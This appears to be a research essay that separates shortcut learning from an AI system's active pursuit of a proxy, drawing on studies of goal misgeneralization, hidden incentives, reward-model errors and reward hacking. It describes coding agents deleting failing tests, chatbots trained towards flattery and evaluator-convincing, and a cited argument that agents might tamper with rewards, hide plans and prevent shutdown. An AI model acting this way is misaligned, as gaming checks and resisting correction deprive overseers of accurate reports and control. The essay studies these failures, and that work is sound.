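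Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, conclude that no objective measure of goal-directedness is possible, partly because goals can always be more or less specific. A mouse that runs to the cheese may want this piece, any cheese, or just something to eat. They also doubt that looking inside a system would reveal its goal. They trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two tasks. Another classifier, trained to tell from a network's weights which task it had learned, did no better than chance.

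That result concerns the raw weights of very simple networks. Arghal and colleagues had more success with activations, the numbers that a network computes while processing an input. They used these to reconstruct a rough map of the maze, including the approximate position of the goal. On average, about 58% of the model's wrong moves would have been right if the reconstructed map had been accurate. But changing the activations at a single layer did not change the model's moves, so it is unclear whether the map guided them.

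These objections are a serious problem for any general verdict on whether a system is an agent. They matter less for a narrower question, such as whether a coding agent would stop deleting tests if deletion no longer improved its results. An investigator can state where they draw the boundary, make a specific change and see what happens. Someone who would draw the boundary elsewhere can still agree on the result. But any one experiment rules out only some of the goals that could explain the behaviour, so the problem of specificity remains.

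### Incentives that training may not find

Even if a system could raise its score by influencing the world, its training process will not necessarily discover this. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) studies what determines whether it does. Auto-induced distributional shift is a change in a system's input data caused by its own outputs. For example, a crash predictor causes a welcome shift of this kind if its warnings lead people to drive more carefully. A predictor trained in summer will also face different data when snow falls, but that shift is not auto-induced because the predictor did not cause the snow.

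Some shifts are harmful. Krueger and colleagues cite a model that predicted a lower risk from pneumonia for asthma patients, who had done well because doctors treated them more aggressively. If a hospital treated them less aggressively because of the prediction, more of them would become seriously ill, making the prediction less accurate.

An incentive for a behaviour is present if the behaviour would improve the system's performance. The incentive is revealed if the learning algorithm, given enough capacity and experience, would learn the behaviour more often than chance, and hidden otherwise. The system pursues the incentive if it actually behaves that way.

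Suppose a recommender is scored on how accurately it predicts clicks, and some users are easier to predict than others. There is then an incentive to drive away the unpredictable users, because doing so would raise the score. The incentive stays hidden from an algorithm that gets no information about how recommendations affect who comes back. An algorithm that gets this information might still not pursue the incentive, perhaps because it is too hard to learn which articles drive people away, or because other ways of raising accuracy work better. Good behaviour in a complicated setting is therefore weak evidence that an incentive is hidden. For this reason, Krueger and colleagues built tests so simple that a learning algorithm would be expected to pursue any incentive revealed to it.

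### A test with two predictions

In one test, a program repeatedly predicts two random numbers, $A$ and $B$, which both have mean zero. $B$ always has variance 1. $A$ normally has variance $\sigma^2$, but if the program predicts more than 0.5 for $B$, the next $A$ will be exactly zero. The loss is the squared error.

If a number has mean zero and variance $v$, then predicting $c$ gives an expected squared error of $v + c^2$. A program that makes the most accurate prediction at every step, zero for both numbers, has an expected total loss per step of

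$$\sigma^2 + 1.$$

A program that predicts zero for $A$ and just over 0.5 for $B$ does worse on $B$ but keeps $A$ at zero. After the first step, its expected loss is

$$0 + (1 + 0.5^2) = 1.25.$$

Steering therefore pays when $\sigma^2$ exceeds 0.25. If $\sigma^2$ were 1, for example, it would reduce the loss from 2 to 1.25.

Ordinary gradient descent does not learn to steer, because it adjusts each prediction to reduce the loss at the current step. For $B$, the expected gradient is $2c$, which always pushes the prediction back towards zero. The incentive to steer is a lower error on $A$ one step later, but the gradient contains no term connecting that benefit to the earlier prediction of $B$.

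### What population-based training changed

Population-based training trains many programs at once. At regular intervals, it replaces the worst-performing 20% with copies of the best-performing 20%, then randomly changes settings such as the learning rate. When Krueger and colleagues added this procedure to the prediction test without changing the loss function, the programs often learned to steer, especially when the population was large and copying was frequent.

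The copying step causes this. If a learner's prediction for $B$ happens to be above 0.5, its next $A$ will be zero. If $\sigma^2$ is large enough, the learner will then tend to have a lower loss when the procedure compares the learners, and the procedure will copy it. Gradient descent still pushes every learner's prediction for $B$ towards zero, but selection pushes it away from zero. Larger populations are more likely to contain an unusual learner for the procedure to copy.

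Krueger and colleagues found a similar effect in a game that a program plays against its own past choices. A program that cooperates loses half a point immediately and gains one point at the next step. They set the learning algorithm to count only immediate reward, so it should have learned not to cooperate. It did learn this without population-based training, but many programs cooperated when that training was used, even when programs were copied after every step.

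In that case, a longer time horizon cannot be the explanation. Krueger and colleagues suggest that the cause is a correlation: cooperation and high reward tend to occur together because a program that cooperates now probably also cooperated a moment ago. They saw the same effect without a population in Q-learning, a standard algorithm that estimates the value of each action. It mostly cooperated in 10 of 30 runs, but only after the researchers set up starting conditions that made this possible. Whether an incentive stays hidden may therefore depend on details of the algorithm that nobody chose for that purpose.

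A later experiment simulated a news feed with ten types of users and ten types of articles. A small network learned to predict clicks and chose which article to put at the top. The simulation was built so that seeing an article increased a user's interest in that type, and users became more likely to return if the top article interested them. Population-based training made the recommender more accurate and sped up its learning. It also made the mix of users and their interests change faster, and made those interests change more overall. Above 60% accuracy, recommenders trained this way caused more change than equally accurate ordinary ones, so higher accuracy alone doesn't explain the difference. Below 60%, they caused less.

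To hide the incentives again, Krueger and colleagues tried context swapping, in which they moved the learners between copies of the environment. The benefit of steering then goes to the next learner to arrive, so steering no longer helps a learner in the comparison. In the simple tests, this reduced unwanted behaviour nearly to the level of ordinary training, though with small populations and very short intervals some programs still cooperated up to 20% of the time. In the news feed, context swapping had no significant effect on how much the users changed under population-based training, and it made learning worse when population-based training was not used. Krueger and colleagues think the method does not suit this setting because the copies of the environment diverge and the best recommendations come to differ between them.

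The ordinary recommenders also changed their users, because the simulation guaranteed that any recommender would. The evidence that training had selected for influence was the additional change at the same level of accuracy. Without such a comparison, a drift in people's interests shows only that the recommender affects them.

### Predictions that alter outcomes

Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues developed a general theory of predictions that change what they predict in *Performative Prediction* (2020). Here the distribution of future examples depends on the rule $h$, unlike the fixed $D$ of ordinary supervised learning, so we can write it as $D_h$. The expected loss after deployment is then

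$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D_h}\big[L(y, h(x))\big],$$

where $h$ appears twice, because it makes the predictions and also influences the data.

A rule is performatively optimal if it minimises this quantity when its own influence on the data is counted. A rule is performatively stable if it is the best one for the data that result from its own use, so that retraining on those data would leave it unchanged. In Krueger and colleagues' prediction test, predicting zero for both numbers is stable, but steering gives a lower loss in the long run if $\sigma^2$ exceeds 0.25. Steering isn't stable, because once $A$ is always zero, retraining on the resulting data would bring the prediction for $B$ back to zero. An algorithm that repeatedly fits the latest data can therefore settle on a rule that does not exploit its influence, while an algorithm that compares rules by their results after deployment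 may find one that does.

### Three questions

Together, these accounts suggest three questions to ask about a behaviour that raises a proxy, though neither Kenton and colleagues nor Krueger and colleagues present the questions in this form.

1. Do the outputs influence the proxy?
2. Did training select the behaviour because of that influence?
3. Does the running system change its actions when the route to a high score changes?

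A system can actively pursue a proxy only if its outputs influence later inputs, labels or measurements. An answer's effect on its own mark doesn't count, since every graded answer has that effect. Even when a system does have this influence, it may be a side effect. An investigator can test for the influence by changing the outputs, keeping everything else the same, and measuring the proxy.

To test whether training selected the behaviour for its influence, developers can retrain the system without that influence and see whether the behaviour disappears. They also need to check for indirect routes of influence. Kenton and colleagues discuss a proposed safeguard that rewards a recommender for the clicks predicted by a model of its users instead of for real clicks. If developers fitted that model to data on how people responded to past recommendations, the recommender could still learn to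 exploit its influence on their opinions.

Run-time adaptation is a change in a deployed system's behavior while its weights stay fixed. To test for it, an investigator changes the route to a high score, gives the system a way to detect the change, and sees whether it switches to the new route. Training should not have covered the change, because otherwise the system may only be repeating a response it learned for that situation. The system also has to be capable of using the new route.

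A behaviour is active pursuit if it influences the proxy and either training responded to that influence or the system adapts at run time to maintain it. If only training responded to the influence, the deployed system may keep doing something that no longer raises its score. A system that adapts at run time can find another way to raise the score when someone blocks the old one. It can do this even if training never rewarded the behaviour, for instance when a user has told it to maximise a number.

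### The questions applied to five systems

| System and its proxy | Do the outputs influence the proxy? | Did training select the behaviour for that influence? | Does the running system adapt? |
|---|---|---|---|
| X-ray classifier: label accuracy | Not on a fixed set of scans | No | No |
| Thermostat: sensor reading close to the target | Yes | No training, but its designers did | No |
| Crime forecast: accuracy on recorded crime | Yes, if it directs patrols | Not if developers only fit it to past records | No |
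| Frozen game-playing policy: game score | Yes | Yes | Usually not |
| Language-model agent: score on its task | Yes | Depends on its training | It can |

If a hospital began to use the X-ray classifier, the predictions might affect which patients receive further tests, and so which diagnoses appear in the next set of training labels. That would be auto-induced distributional shift, but it would be active pursuit only if training also began to favour predictions because of their effect on the labels.

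A thermostat responds to an open window by running the heater for longer. It is applying the same rule to the new temperature, and that rule works only as long as running the heater warms the room.

Suppose a program forecasts crime in two districts that each have 100 offences a month. Police record 60% of offences where they patrol and 30% elsewhere. If the program forecasts more crime in one district and the police patrol there, they will record 60 offences in that district and 30 in the other. The forecast will look correct, and the developers will train next month's version on these records. The program has influenced its own accuracy, but its training did not favour forecasts for having that effect. Training would do so if the developers ran several versions in different cities and kept whichever proved most accurate after deployment. Like population-based training, that procedure could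 select a version because its forecasts make themselves come true.

Reinforcement learning selects a game-playing policy because its moves raise the score. If someone reversed the controls after training, the frozen policy would usually keep pressing the old buttons and lose. A policy with memory might do better if its training had included both layouts, since it could learn to switch after a few failed moves. It would then pass a test with reversed controls, so an investigator would need to try a layout absent from its training. A policy can also keep its skill in a new setting but use it for the wrong goal, a failure called goal misgeneralization.

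The maze experiments suggest that a language-model agent can adapt at run time, but they do not establish that any particular behaviour is an adaptation. When the coding agent deleted a failing integration test, the deletion influenced the test results, but it could have come from imitation, from rewards in training or from a choice the agent made during the job. An investigator could repeat the job many times in otherwise identical runs, telling the agent in half of them that the scoring program counts missing tests as failures. If the agent deleted tests just as often in those runs, a learned habit would be the better explanation. If it stopped, the deletions probably depended on their effect on the score, although the investigator would have to rule out that the agent had simply taken the notice as an instruction to leave the tests alone.

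## Cases that combine a learned shortcut with action

In goal misgeneralization, an agent learns a misleading cue, as an X-ray classifier can, and then uses its skills to pursue a goal that matched the intended one only during training. A shortcut can also get into the reward. Developers often train one model to predict which behaviour people prefer, then train a second model to score well with the first. The second model can then end up pursuing the first model's mistakes.

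### The coin at the end of the level

In *Objective Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Koch, Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to play CoinRun, a simple video game. The player starts at the left of a level and earns a reward by getting past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. In training, the coin was always at the far right. The agent practised on 100,000 automatically generated levels, so it could not succeed by memorising one sequence of moves.

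For the test, the researchers put the coin in random places that the agent could reach. The agent still got past the obstacles and enemies, but it mostly ignored the coin and carried on to the end of the level, collecting the coin only when it happened to run into it. In *Goal Misgeneralization*, Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) repeated the experiment and also tested the agent with an invisible coin. The agent's average reward hardly changed, which suggests that it had been getting its coins by accident.

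In training, going for the coin and going to the far right required the same moves, so both earned the same reward. Koch and colleagues suspect that the agent learned to go right because "move right" is a simple rule for choosing actions.

They then trained more agents with the coin in a random place in 2%, 3%, 6% or 11% of the training levels. The more often the coin moved in training, the less often the agent ran past it in the test. Accounts differ on how much 2% helped. A commenter on *Empirical Observations of Objective Robustness Failures* (jbkjr and Langosco, 2021), a post by members of the same team, read the chart as showing that 2% cut these failures to about a third. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) describes 2% as enough to prevent them. The commenter also noticed that agents trained with more moved coins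 died or got stuck more often. An agent that dies early can't run past the coin, so the drop in failures may slightly overstate how well the agents had learned to seek the coin.

Shah and colleagues moved the coin more often during training, but not as far. Agents trained with the coin anywhere in the last fifth of the level could find it anywhere in the test levels.

### Losing a skill or misusing it

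A robot that meets unfamiliar conditions may stop working. Koch and colleagues call this a failure of capability and distinguish it from the CoinRun result, in which the agent stayed competent. They consider the second kind of failure potentially more dangerous because incompetence leads to accidents, whereas a capable agent with the wrong goal can use its abilities to reach states that are arbitrarily bad by the intended standard.

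An example from Shah and colleagues shows how an agent's competence can make a result worse. The agent had to visit coloured spheres in an order that changed each episode, gaining reward for a correct visit and losing reward for a wrong one. In training, it often had a partner that visited the spheres in the right order, and it learned to follow that partner. The researchers then gave it a partner that always chose a wrong sphere. The agent followed this partner around the obstacles and kept losing reward, ending with far less than if it had moved at random. When they instead turned the agent's view upside down, it got stuck near the edge of the map and lost much less reward.

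The agent could see its past rewards, so it had the information to notice that something was wrong. It adjusted its path to stay with the partner but not to protect its score. Another team had built this agent to study learning by imitation, so unlike the CoinRun failure, this one did not come from an environment designed to produce it.

A later version of the CoinRun paper used a test by Orseau and colleagues to make the distinction between the two kinds of failure precise. The test estimates the probability that a system is an agent with a goal rather than a device that responds to whatever is directly in front of it. The researchers applied it to scripted movements on a grid. When the script always walked to where the goal used to be, the test gave a probability of more than 99.9% that it was an agent. When the script could follow only one path and moved at random elsewhere, the probability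 was about 7%. The test can therefore distinguish the two patterns in a case where the answer is already known. Koch and colleagues did not apply it to the CoinRun agent, and they say the calculation quickly becomes impractical in large environments.

The researchers also examined the two parts of the trained CoinRun agent, an actor that chose moves and a critic that estimated future reward. The critic gave high values to the end of the level whether or not a coin was there. When they made the end wall permeable, the critic's estimate peaked just before the wall, but the actor went through it in all 114 cases. The actor's behaviour therefore fits "keep going right" better than "get to the end of the level".

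Koch and colleagues treat goal misgeneralization as one form of a wider problem, the failure of learned systems on unfamiliar data. They mention shortcuts and spurious correlations in classifiers as other forms, and suggest that methods for making classifiers rely on stable features might also help agents learn what causes their reward. Abdel Sadek and colleagues draw the same comparison but say that goal misgeneralization emphasises "shortcut *reward functions*, rather than shortcut policies". On this view, the CoinRun agent learned the wrong goal, although it also learned good ways of reaching it.

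Shah and colleagues list the pneumonia classifier as a case of goal misgeneralization, with "detect hospital" as its wrong goal. Their definition allows this because it requires only that the system's behaviour be consistent with a goal. The system does not need to represent the goal internally, and its outputs do not need to affect anything. So listing a system as a case of goal misgeneralization is not in itself evidence that it actively pursues anything.

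### When telling examples are rare

The CoinRun agent was never trained on a level in which the coin was somewhere else. Abdel Sadek and colleagues studied what happens when such levels occasionally appear in training. In one of their tasks, a mouse gets a reward for reaching cheese that is usually in the top left corner of a maze. Let $\alpha$ be the share of training levels in which going to the corner and going to the cheese give different results, and suppose the total reward in each level is between 0 and 1.

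A mouse that always heads for the corner can do perfectly in all the other levels. It loses at most 1 in each level where the two goals differ, so its average reward is at most $\alpha$ below the best possible. Training rarely finds the very best policy and usually stops somewhere within a margin $\varepsilon$ of it. If

$$\alpha \le \varepsilon,$$

the corner-seeking policy is good enough for training to stop there. If the cheese is away from the corner in 1% of levels, for example, this mouse could get 99% of the available reward in training and none in a building where the cheese is never in the corner.

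The proof shows that training can produce the wrong goal, but not how likely this is. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) similarly concludes that an agent trained in an environment ambiguous between goals may misgeneralize. In the experiments by Abdel Sadek and colleagues, ordinary training did produce the wrong goal. In two of the three tasks, this continued until levels that distinguish the goals made up about 10% of the training levels. In the third, about 1% was enough to prevent it.

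Abdel Sadek and colleagues propose training on the levels where the agent's regret is highest. Regret is the best achievable reward in a level minus the reward the agent's policy gets. A corner-seeking mouse has no regret when the cheese is in the corner and a lot when the cheese is elsewhere, so a program that looks for high regret will keep choosing levels with the cheese outside the corner. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that a policy within $\varepsilon$ of the lowest possible worst-case regret is also within $\varepsilon$ of the best average reward, however the mix of levels changes after training.

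In the corner task, all the regret-based methods worked when only 1% of the levels were telling. But these methods require the training program to estimate the best achievable reward. In a task with keys and chests, one estimation method used the highest reward the agent had ever obtained in the level. The agent seldom did well in the telling levels by chance, so the estimates were poor, and the more flexible of the two regret-based algorithms did worse than ordinary training. The approach also assumes that the reward is correct in unusual levels, where designers' mistakes often occur.

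### How a classifier's mistake becomes a target

When nobody can write down a suitable reward, developers often learn one from comparisons. They show people two attempts at a task, ask which is better, and train a reward model to predict the answers. If $\hat r(A)$ and $\hat r(B)$ are the model's scores for two attempts, the usual formula for the probability that a person prefers $B$ is

$$P(B \text{ preferred to } A) = \frac{e^{\hat r(B)}}{e^{\hat r(A)} + e^{\hat r(B)}}.$$

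Training a reward model is a classification task in which each example is a pair of attempts and the label marks which attempt was preferred. Like any other classifier, the reward model can learn shortcuts.

Tien, He and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, traced such a mistake from the reward model to the behaviour of simulated robots. In one task, a robot arm had to feed a person with a spoon. A program compared attempts using a known true reward, so the labels in the main experiment were correct. But nearly all the attempts approached the mouth from the front, and the reward model learned to rely on the signed distance between spoon and mouth instead of the absolute distance.

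Let $x$ be the spoon's distance in front of the mouth in centimetres, with negative values behind it. A sensible reward for position would be $-|x|$, but the learned reward behaved more like $-x$. Both formulas give −10 for a spoon that stops 10 cm in front of the mouth and 0 for a spoon at the mouth, and they rank all attempts from the front in the same order. For a spoon 10 cm behind the mouth, however, $-|x|$ gives −10 and $-x$ gives +10, which is higher than the reward for feeding the person.

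As long as the reward model only ranked attempts like those in its training data, this mistake did little harm. It ranked 97.6% of the test pairs correctly. The next step was to use its scores as the reward for training a new policy $\pi$, which means looking for the policy with the highest expected score. If we write the learned reward as the true reward plus an error, $\hat r = r + e$, that score is

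$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[\hat r] = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}[r] + \mathbb{E}_{\pi}[e].$$

The policy's reward rises as much when the reward model overrates an attempt by 10 points as when the attempt is really 10 points better. The policy also chooses which attempts to make, so training can move it to attempts that the reward model scores inaccurately. In the feeding task, training led the robot to move the spoon towards the head and even behind it.

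Tien and colleagues found the same pattern when a robot arm had to reach a target and when it had to scratch an itch.

| Task | Reward model's accuracy on test pairs | Success after training on the learned reward | Success after training on the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching | 96.6% | 10.0% | 82.7% |
| Feeding | 97.6% | 60.3% | 99.0% |
| Scratching | 92.8% | 1.3% | 97.0% |

A low success rate could also mean that the policy was badly trained. To check, Tien and colleagues used the learned reward to score both the policy trained on it and a policy trained on the true reward. In the feeding task, the first policy scored 277 and the second only 124, although the second performed the task much better. The first policy had therefore done well by the reward it was trained on. In a fourth task, in which a simulated animal had to run, the reward model trained on the most data gave the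 better policy the higher score, so the researchers attributed the poor result to the policy's training.

In the reaching task, the original mistake was small. The reward model gave slightly higher scores to attempts with faster-moving joints, because speed and reward were weakly correlated in its data, which included no attempts with very fast spinning. The policy learned to fold the arm and spin it so fast that even this slight effect added up to a high score. The reward model had correctly ranked attempts with a folded arm below successful ones, but it ranked folding and spinning above both.

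Accuracy on test pairs did not reliably predict these failures. In one comparison, a reward model with 99.5% validation accuracy produced a worse policy than one with 98.5%. When the policy was penalised for straying from the reward model's training data, it learned to exploit the penalty as well, and performance got worse. Removing irrelevant inputs such as joint speed helped greatly in the reaching task but not in the feeding task, where the robot needed the misleading input, the distance to the mouth.

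The reward model applied a fixed rule and did nothing to bring about the attempts it overrated. The policy learned to produce those attempts because they raised its score, so it counts as actively pursuing a proxy under the second of the three questions. The experiments do not test whether the finished policy would have found another way to get a high score if someone had blocked the first.

### Reward models for language models

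Developers use the same method to train chatbots. In *Rectifying Shortcut Behaviors in Preference-based Reward Learning*, Ye, Zheng and Zhang (2025) describe reward models that favour long answers, an agreeable tone or flattery because the answers people preferred tended to have these features. They treat such preferences as shortcuts like those found in image classifiers. When they trained reward models to rely less on these features, the language models trained with those reward models also relied less on the features. This is good evidence that reward models pass the mistake on to language models. *DynaCF* (2026) also says that policy training can amplify a reward model's shortcuts.

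Some papers, such as *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2026), treat "reward hacking," "goal misgeneralization" and "shortcut learning" as names for the same thing. But a chatbot that pads its answers to exploit a reward model gets a high reward, while the CoinRun agent that runs past the coin gets a low one. Koch and colleagues use this difference to separate goal misgeneralization from failures caused by a badly specified reward. The two problems also need different fixes, because a more accurate reward would help the chatbot but not the CoinRun agent, whose reward was already correct.

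### Where the error comes from and what the system does

In some of the cases so far, the training data left open what the system should do, and in others the label or reward was itself wrong. The cases also differ in whether the system only classifies or acts as well.

| Source of the error | The system only classifies | The system acts |
|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous training data | X-ray classifier that relies on the hospital; reward model that relies on signed distance | CoinRun agent that runs past the coin |
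| Flawed label or reward | Stroke predictor trained on billing codes | Robot trained to maximise the flawed learned reward |

To find the right row, an investigator can ask how the training measure would score the unwanted behaviour. The X-ray classifier's mistakes at a new hospital would be marked wrong if checked against correct labels, and the CoinRun agent gets no reward for passing the coin. The stroke predictor, by contrast, gets full marks for finding people who use a lot of health care, provided that they have the billing code, and the feeding robot gets a high score for putting the spoon in the wrong place. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes another case for the bottom-right cell, an experiment in which human feedback made AI systems better at convincing evaluators that their answers were correct, but no better at answering correctly.

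The feeding example appears in the table twice, once because ambiguous data misled the reward model and once because the reward model's mistake gave the policy a flawed reward.

Sometimes we cannot tell which row a case belongs in. Shah and colleagues discuss InstructGPT, an early OpenAI chatbot that gave detailed advice on shoplifting although its developers had trained it to be harmless as well as helpful. It may have seen few harmful requests in training and learned to be informative whatever the question, which would be goal misgeneralization. But the people who rated its answers had instructions to put helpfulness first, so they might have rated this answer highly, in which case the reward was at fault. One of the developers guessed that the ratings for such answers had been inconsistent, and Shah and colleagues do not decide between the explanations.

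### Whether "it is only a shortcut" is a reply

The X-ray classifier has only learned a shortcut and is not pursuing a proxy, because a fixed response to traces of the hospital explains everything it does.

A learned shortcut may explain how an agent came to have its goal without showing that it has none. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained 108 agents to find objects such as a red cross in small mazes. They then put two objects in each maze, often ones the agent had never been trained to find, and recorded which it reached first. The shape of the training object usually influenced the choice more than its colour did, and preferences from a first round of training often survived a second round with a different object. A learned cue therefore explains much of what these agents went after. Their choices were also fairly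 consistent. Brown and Young used some of an agent's choices to give each object a score, and in 90% of the remaining pairs the scores correctly predicted which object the agent would reach more often. Training did not require this consistency, since it only rewarded the agents for reaching one kind of object at a time.

The agents were small networks in toy mazes, but their behavior shows that a system can learn a target from a cue and also actively pursue it. They had to find a way through a new maze each time, so a habit of turning in one direction would not have worked.

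The critic has a better case against CoinRun. An agent that always moves right and jumps when something is in the way would pass most of the tests that Koch and colleagues describe. A more informative test would be a level where the agent had to go back to the left for a while to reach the end. If the agent took the detour, the goal of reaching the end would explain its behaviour better than a habit of moving right. If it was capable of the detour but stayed pressed against a wall, the habit would be the better explanation. Their cheese experiment comes closer to such a test. After training with the cheese always in the top right corner, the agent still went to that corner when the cheese was elsewhere, even though each maze required a different route. But it had trained on many different mazes, so this is not clear evidence of run-time adaptation.

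The claim that a system "pursues a proxy" can also mean either that it goes after something that went along with reward in training or that training selected its behaviour for its effect on a flawed score. Koch and colleagues use the first meaning when they call the end of the level a proxy. Reaching it went along with reward in training, but it was never the measured score, and the agent's score fell when it kept going there. The agent that followed a bad partner also lost reward that it could see. Both cases are evidence that an agent can go after something other than its reward, but neither shows an agent finding a new way to keep its reward high. The robot that moved the spoon behind the head is evidence that the second can happen. Here the critic would be right about the reward model but wrong about the robot. Researchers disagree similarly about coding agents that cheat on tests, and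 calling the cheating a shortcut does not settle whether the agent would switch to another method if that one stopped working.

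## Why the two failures are confused, and what would count as evidence

Arguments that advanced AI could become dangerous are mostly about systems that would look for another way to reach a goal if someone blocked the first. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) presents a recent version. It warns that people could permanently lose control of generalist agents, AI systems that could plan and act on almost any task that people can do. The argument rests on three premises, although the paper does not number them this way.

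1. Underdetermination: the training signal does not settle what a system learns.
2. Pursuit: some trained systems go after a proxy, or another goal that nobody intended, in new situations and by means that they did not rehearse in training.
3. Harm: more capable systems would do this in ways that seriously hurt people, and would resist correction.

Bengio and colleagues describe two underdetermination problems. Developers may choose an objective that leaves out something they care about, as King Midas did when he wished that everything he touched would turn to gold. Or they may choose the correct objective, but a wrong goal fits the training data equally well, as happened with the CoinRun agent.

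Bengio and colleagues defend the premise about pursuit with a story about a bear. A trainer gives a bear cub fish for doing tricks. Once the cub has grown into a grizzly and notices its strength, it can take the fish, though nobody trained it to, and it has no more reason to do the tricks. For an AI agent, the reward is a number stored in a computer. An agent that understood this might overwrite the number, which they call reward tampering. The agent would presumably get no chance to practise this during training, when people watch it closely, so it would have to work out the possibility for itself.

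Bengio and colleagues argue that such an agent would be dangerous because, to receive the highest possible reward for as long as possible, it would have to prevent people from switching it off. Until it was strong enough to do that, it would do better to hide its plans. They add that staying in operation helps with nearly any goal, so the danger does not depend on tampering. They expect the risk to grow with capability, because a more capable system is more likely to escape control and could do more damage afterwards.

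The claim about pursuit is the weakest step in the argument. Bengio and colleagues cite a proof that, under assumptions they call mild, the policy with the highest long-term reward is one that tampers. But training does not always find the best policy, and Krueger and colleagues' experiments with hidden incentives show that a learning algorithm can fail to find even a simple way of raising its score. Bengio and colleagues also assume that a trained agent keeps trying to maximise the reward it expects, whereas the CoinRun agent ran past its reward. The claim that training produces pursuit therefore needs its own empirical evidence. The evidence that Bengio and colleagues cite consists of weak forms of tampering in scenarios that researchers engineered to produce it.

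### What a shortcut is evidence for

Shortcut learning is excellent evidence for underdetermination, where more than one rule fits the same examples. Geirhos and colleagues note that their network could not have inferred from its pictures of stars and moons that people meant it to classify them by shape. The same holds for an agent, because underdetermination depends on which rules fit the examples, not on whether those rules pick labels or actions.

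A classifier's use of a shortcut is not evidence that it is pursuing a proxy. The pneumonia classifier did nothing to keep its score up at a new hospital. The shortcut doesn't support the premise about harm either. A wrong diagnosis can kill a patient, but the network does nothing to stop a developer from retraining it.

Bengio and colleagues make the same distinction. They give detecting cancer in medical images as an example of a narrow skill, and think that narrow systems are unlikely to have the general knowledge needed to escape human control. Their proposed alternative to agents, called "Scientist AI", is a predictor. It would estimate how probable statements are, including the statement that an agent's next action will cause harm, but would not act on the world. The proposal would make little sense if a predictor's mistakes and an agent's pursuit of a goal were the same failure. They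 do see one danger in prediction, which is that a forecast of an election might influence the result. To avoid this, they would have the system predict what would happen in an imagined world where its forecast has no effect.

### Tetris, wolves and university rankings

Many texts nevertheless group the two failures together. Geirhos and colleagues list a program that paused Tetris to avoid losing as an example of shortcut learning, and they say reward hacking is possible because reward functions contain "unexpected shortcuts".

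The details of the Tetris program support the opposite conclusion. The program starts from a recording of a person playing and picks out values in the game's memory that tend to rise as the person makes progress. It then searches through many sequences of button presses in a simulated copy of the game, looks some way ahead, and keeps the sequence that makes those values rise most. This worked badly in Tetris. Placing a piece earns a few points, so the program stacked pieces as fast as it could and never completed a line. Just before the next piece would have ended the game, the program paused the game and left it paused.

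Pausing Tetris to avoid losing is not a shortcut as Geirhos and colleagues define the term. A shortcut fails once an accidental correlation disappears, but pausing prevents a loss in any game of Tetris. Pausing was not a fixed habit either. In Bubble Bobble, the same program paused for about a thousand frames when its last life was in danger, searched until it came across a promising continuation, then resumed play and killed three monsters. The Tetris episode alone would not have justified crediting the program with a goal, but the program's design and its behaviour in Bubble Bobble do, because they show that it changes its actions at run time according to how they would affect its measure of progress.

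Even so, the program is poor evidence for the premise about pursuit. A programmer wrote its search procedure by hand, so the example does not show whether training produces systems that search for ways to raise a score.

Wording adds to the confusion. Geirhos and colleagues describe an Amazon hiring tool that preferred men. They write that removing applicants' names did not help because the model "always found a way around", for instance by inferring gender from the names of women's colleges. This sounds like an agent getting past an obstacle. A plainer explanation is that several items on a résumé indicate gender, and past hiring decisions correlated with all of them, so a training algorithm without names will put weight on colleges. The finished model does not look for a replacement when someone deletes a field. Geirhos and colleagues warn against anthropomorphism a few pages later, so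 the phrase is probably shorthand.

Saying that an algorithm "wants" something causes the same trouble. "The algorithm wants clicks" could mean that training strengthened the outputs people clicked on, that the running system would switch to different outputs if the current ones stopped attracting clicks, or only that the company earns money from clicks. It is easy to mistake evidence for one of these claims for evidence of all three.

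Weng (2024), in *Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning*, calls shortcut learning "a concept closely related to reward hacking" and gives the example of a classifier that tells wolves from huskies by the snow in the background. The two are connected in that training a classifier already optimises a proxy. The loss on the training data stands in for the loss on later data, and a rule based on snow can make the training loss very low. But the optimising stops when training does, and the finished classifier does nothing to put snow in photographs. Less than a month later, Deng and Yang (2024) quoted Weng's sentence at the start of a post written to expand on the link.

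Weng also includes goal misgeneralization among the concepts that refer to some form of reward hacking, and lists the 2008 financial crisis as a real-life example alongside social media recommenders. Such lists are common. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, by Skalse, Howe and colleagues, opens with three cases. A boat in a racing game circles, collecting bonuses, instead of finishing the course. An electronic circuit designed by simulated evolution picks up radio signals from nearby computers instead of generating its own. Universities reject their best-qualified applicants to look more selective and rise in the rankings.

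The three cases have little in common except that a measure went wrong in each. The boat's circling is active pursuit of a proxy because training selected it for earning points, although a frozen policy might keep circling after the bonuses were removed. The circuit is closer to the X-ray classifier. It relied on signals that happened to be present while engineers were testing it, did nothing to produce them, and would presumably stop working in a room without computers. People at the universities know how the rankings work and could switch to another trick if the publishers changed the formula. Someone who reads the list quickly may assume that the circuit could plan ahead as they can.

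Bengio and colleagues also compare reward hacking to companies whose lawyers look for legal ways to avoid tax. The comparison explains well what exploiting a loophole means. But because tax lawyers are people doing a job, we know they will look for new loopholes when a legislature closes the old ones, and we can't infer from this that a trained network would do the same.

Goodhart's law, the maxim that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target, also covers both failures. Weng reproduces a division of the law into four variants, some of which don't require anything to pursue the measure. For example, if a hospital tests a hundred X-ray models and buys the one with the top score, it has partly selected for luck, and the model will probably do somewhat worse in use. Another variant requires an adversary with its own goals, such as a student who pursues a higher score by learning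 what an essay-grading program rewards.

The formal definition that Skalse and colleagues go on to give is broader still. Let $J_1(\pi)$ and $J_2(\pi)$ be the total reward that a policy $\pi$ can expect under two reward functions, one the proxy and the other the true reward. The pair is hackable if there are two policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$ such that

$$J_1(\pi) < J_1(\pi') \quad\text{and}\quad J_2(\pi) > J_2(\pi').$$

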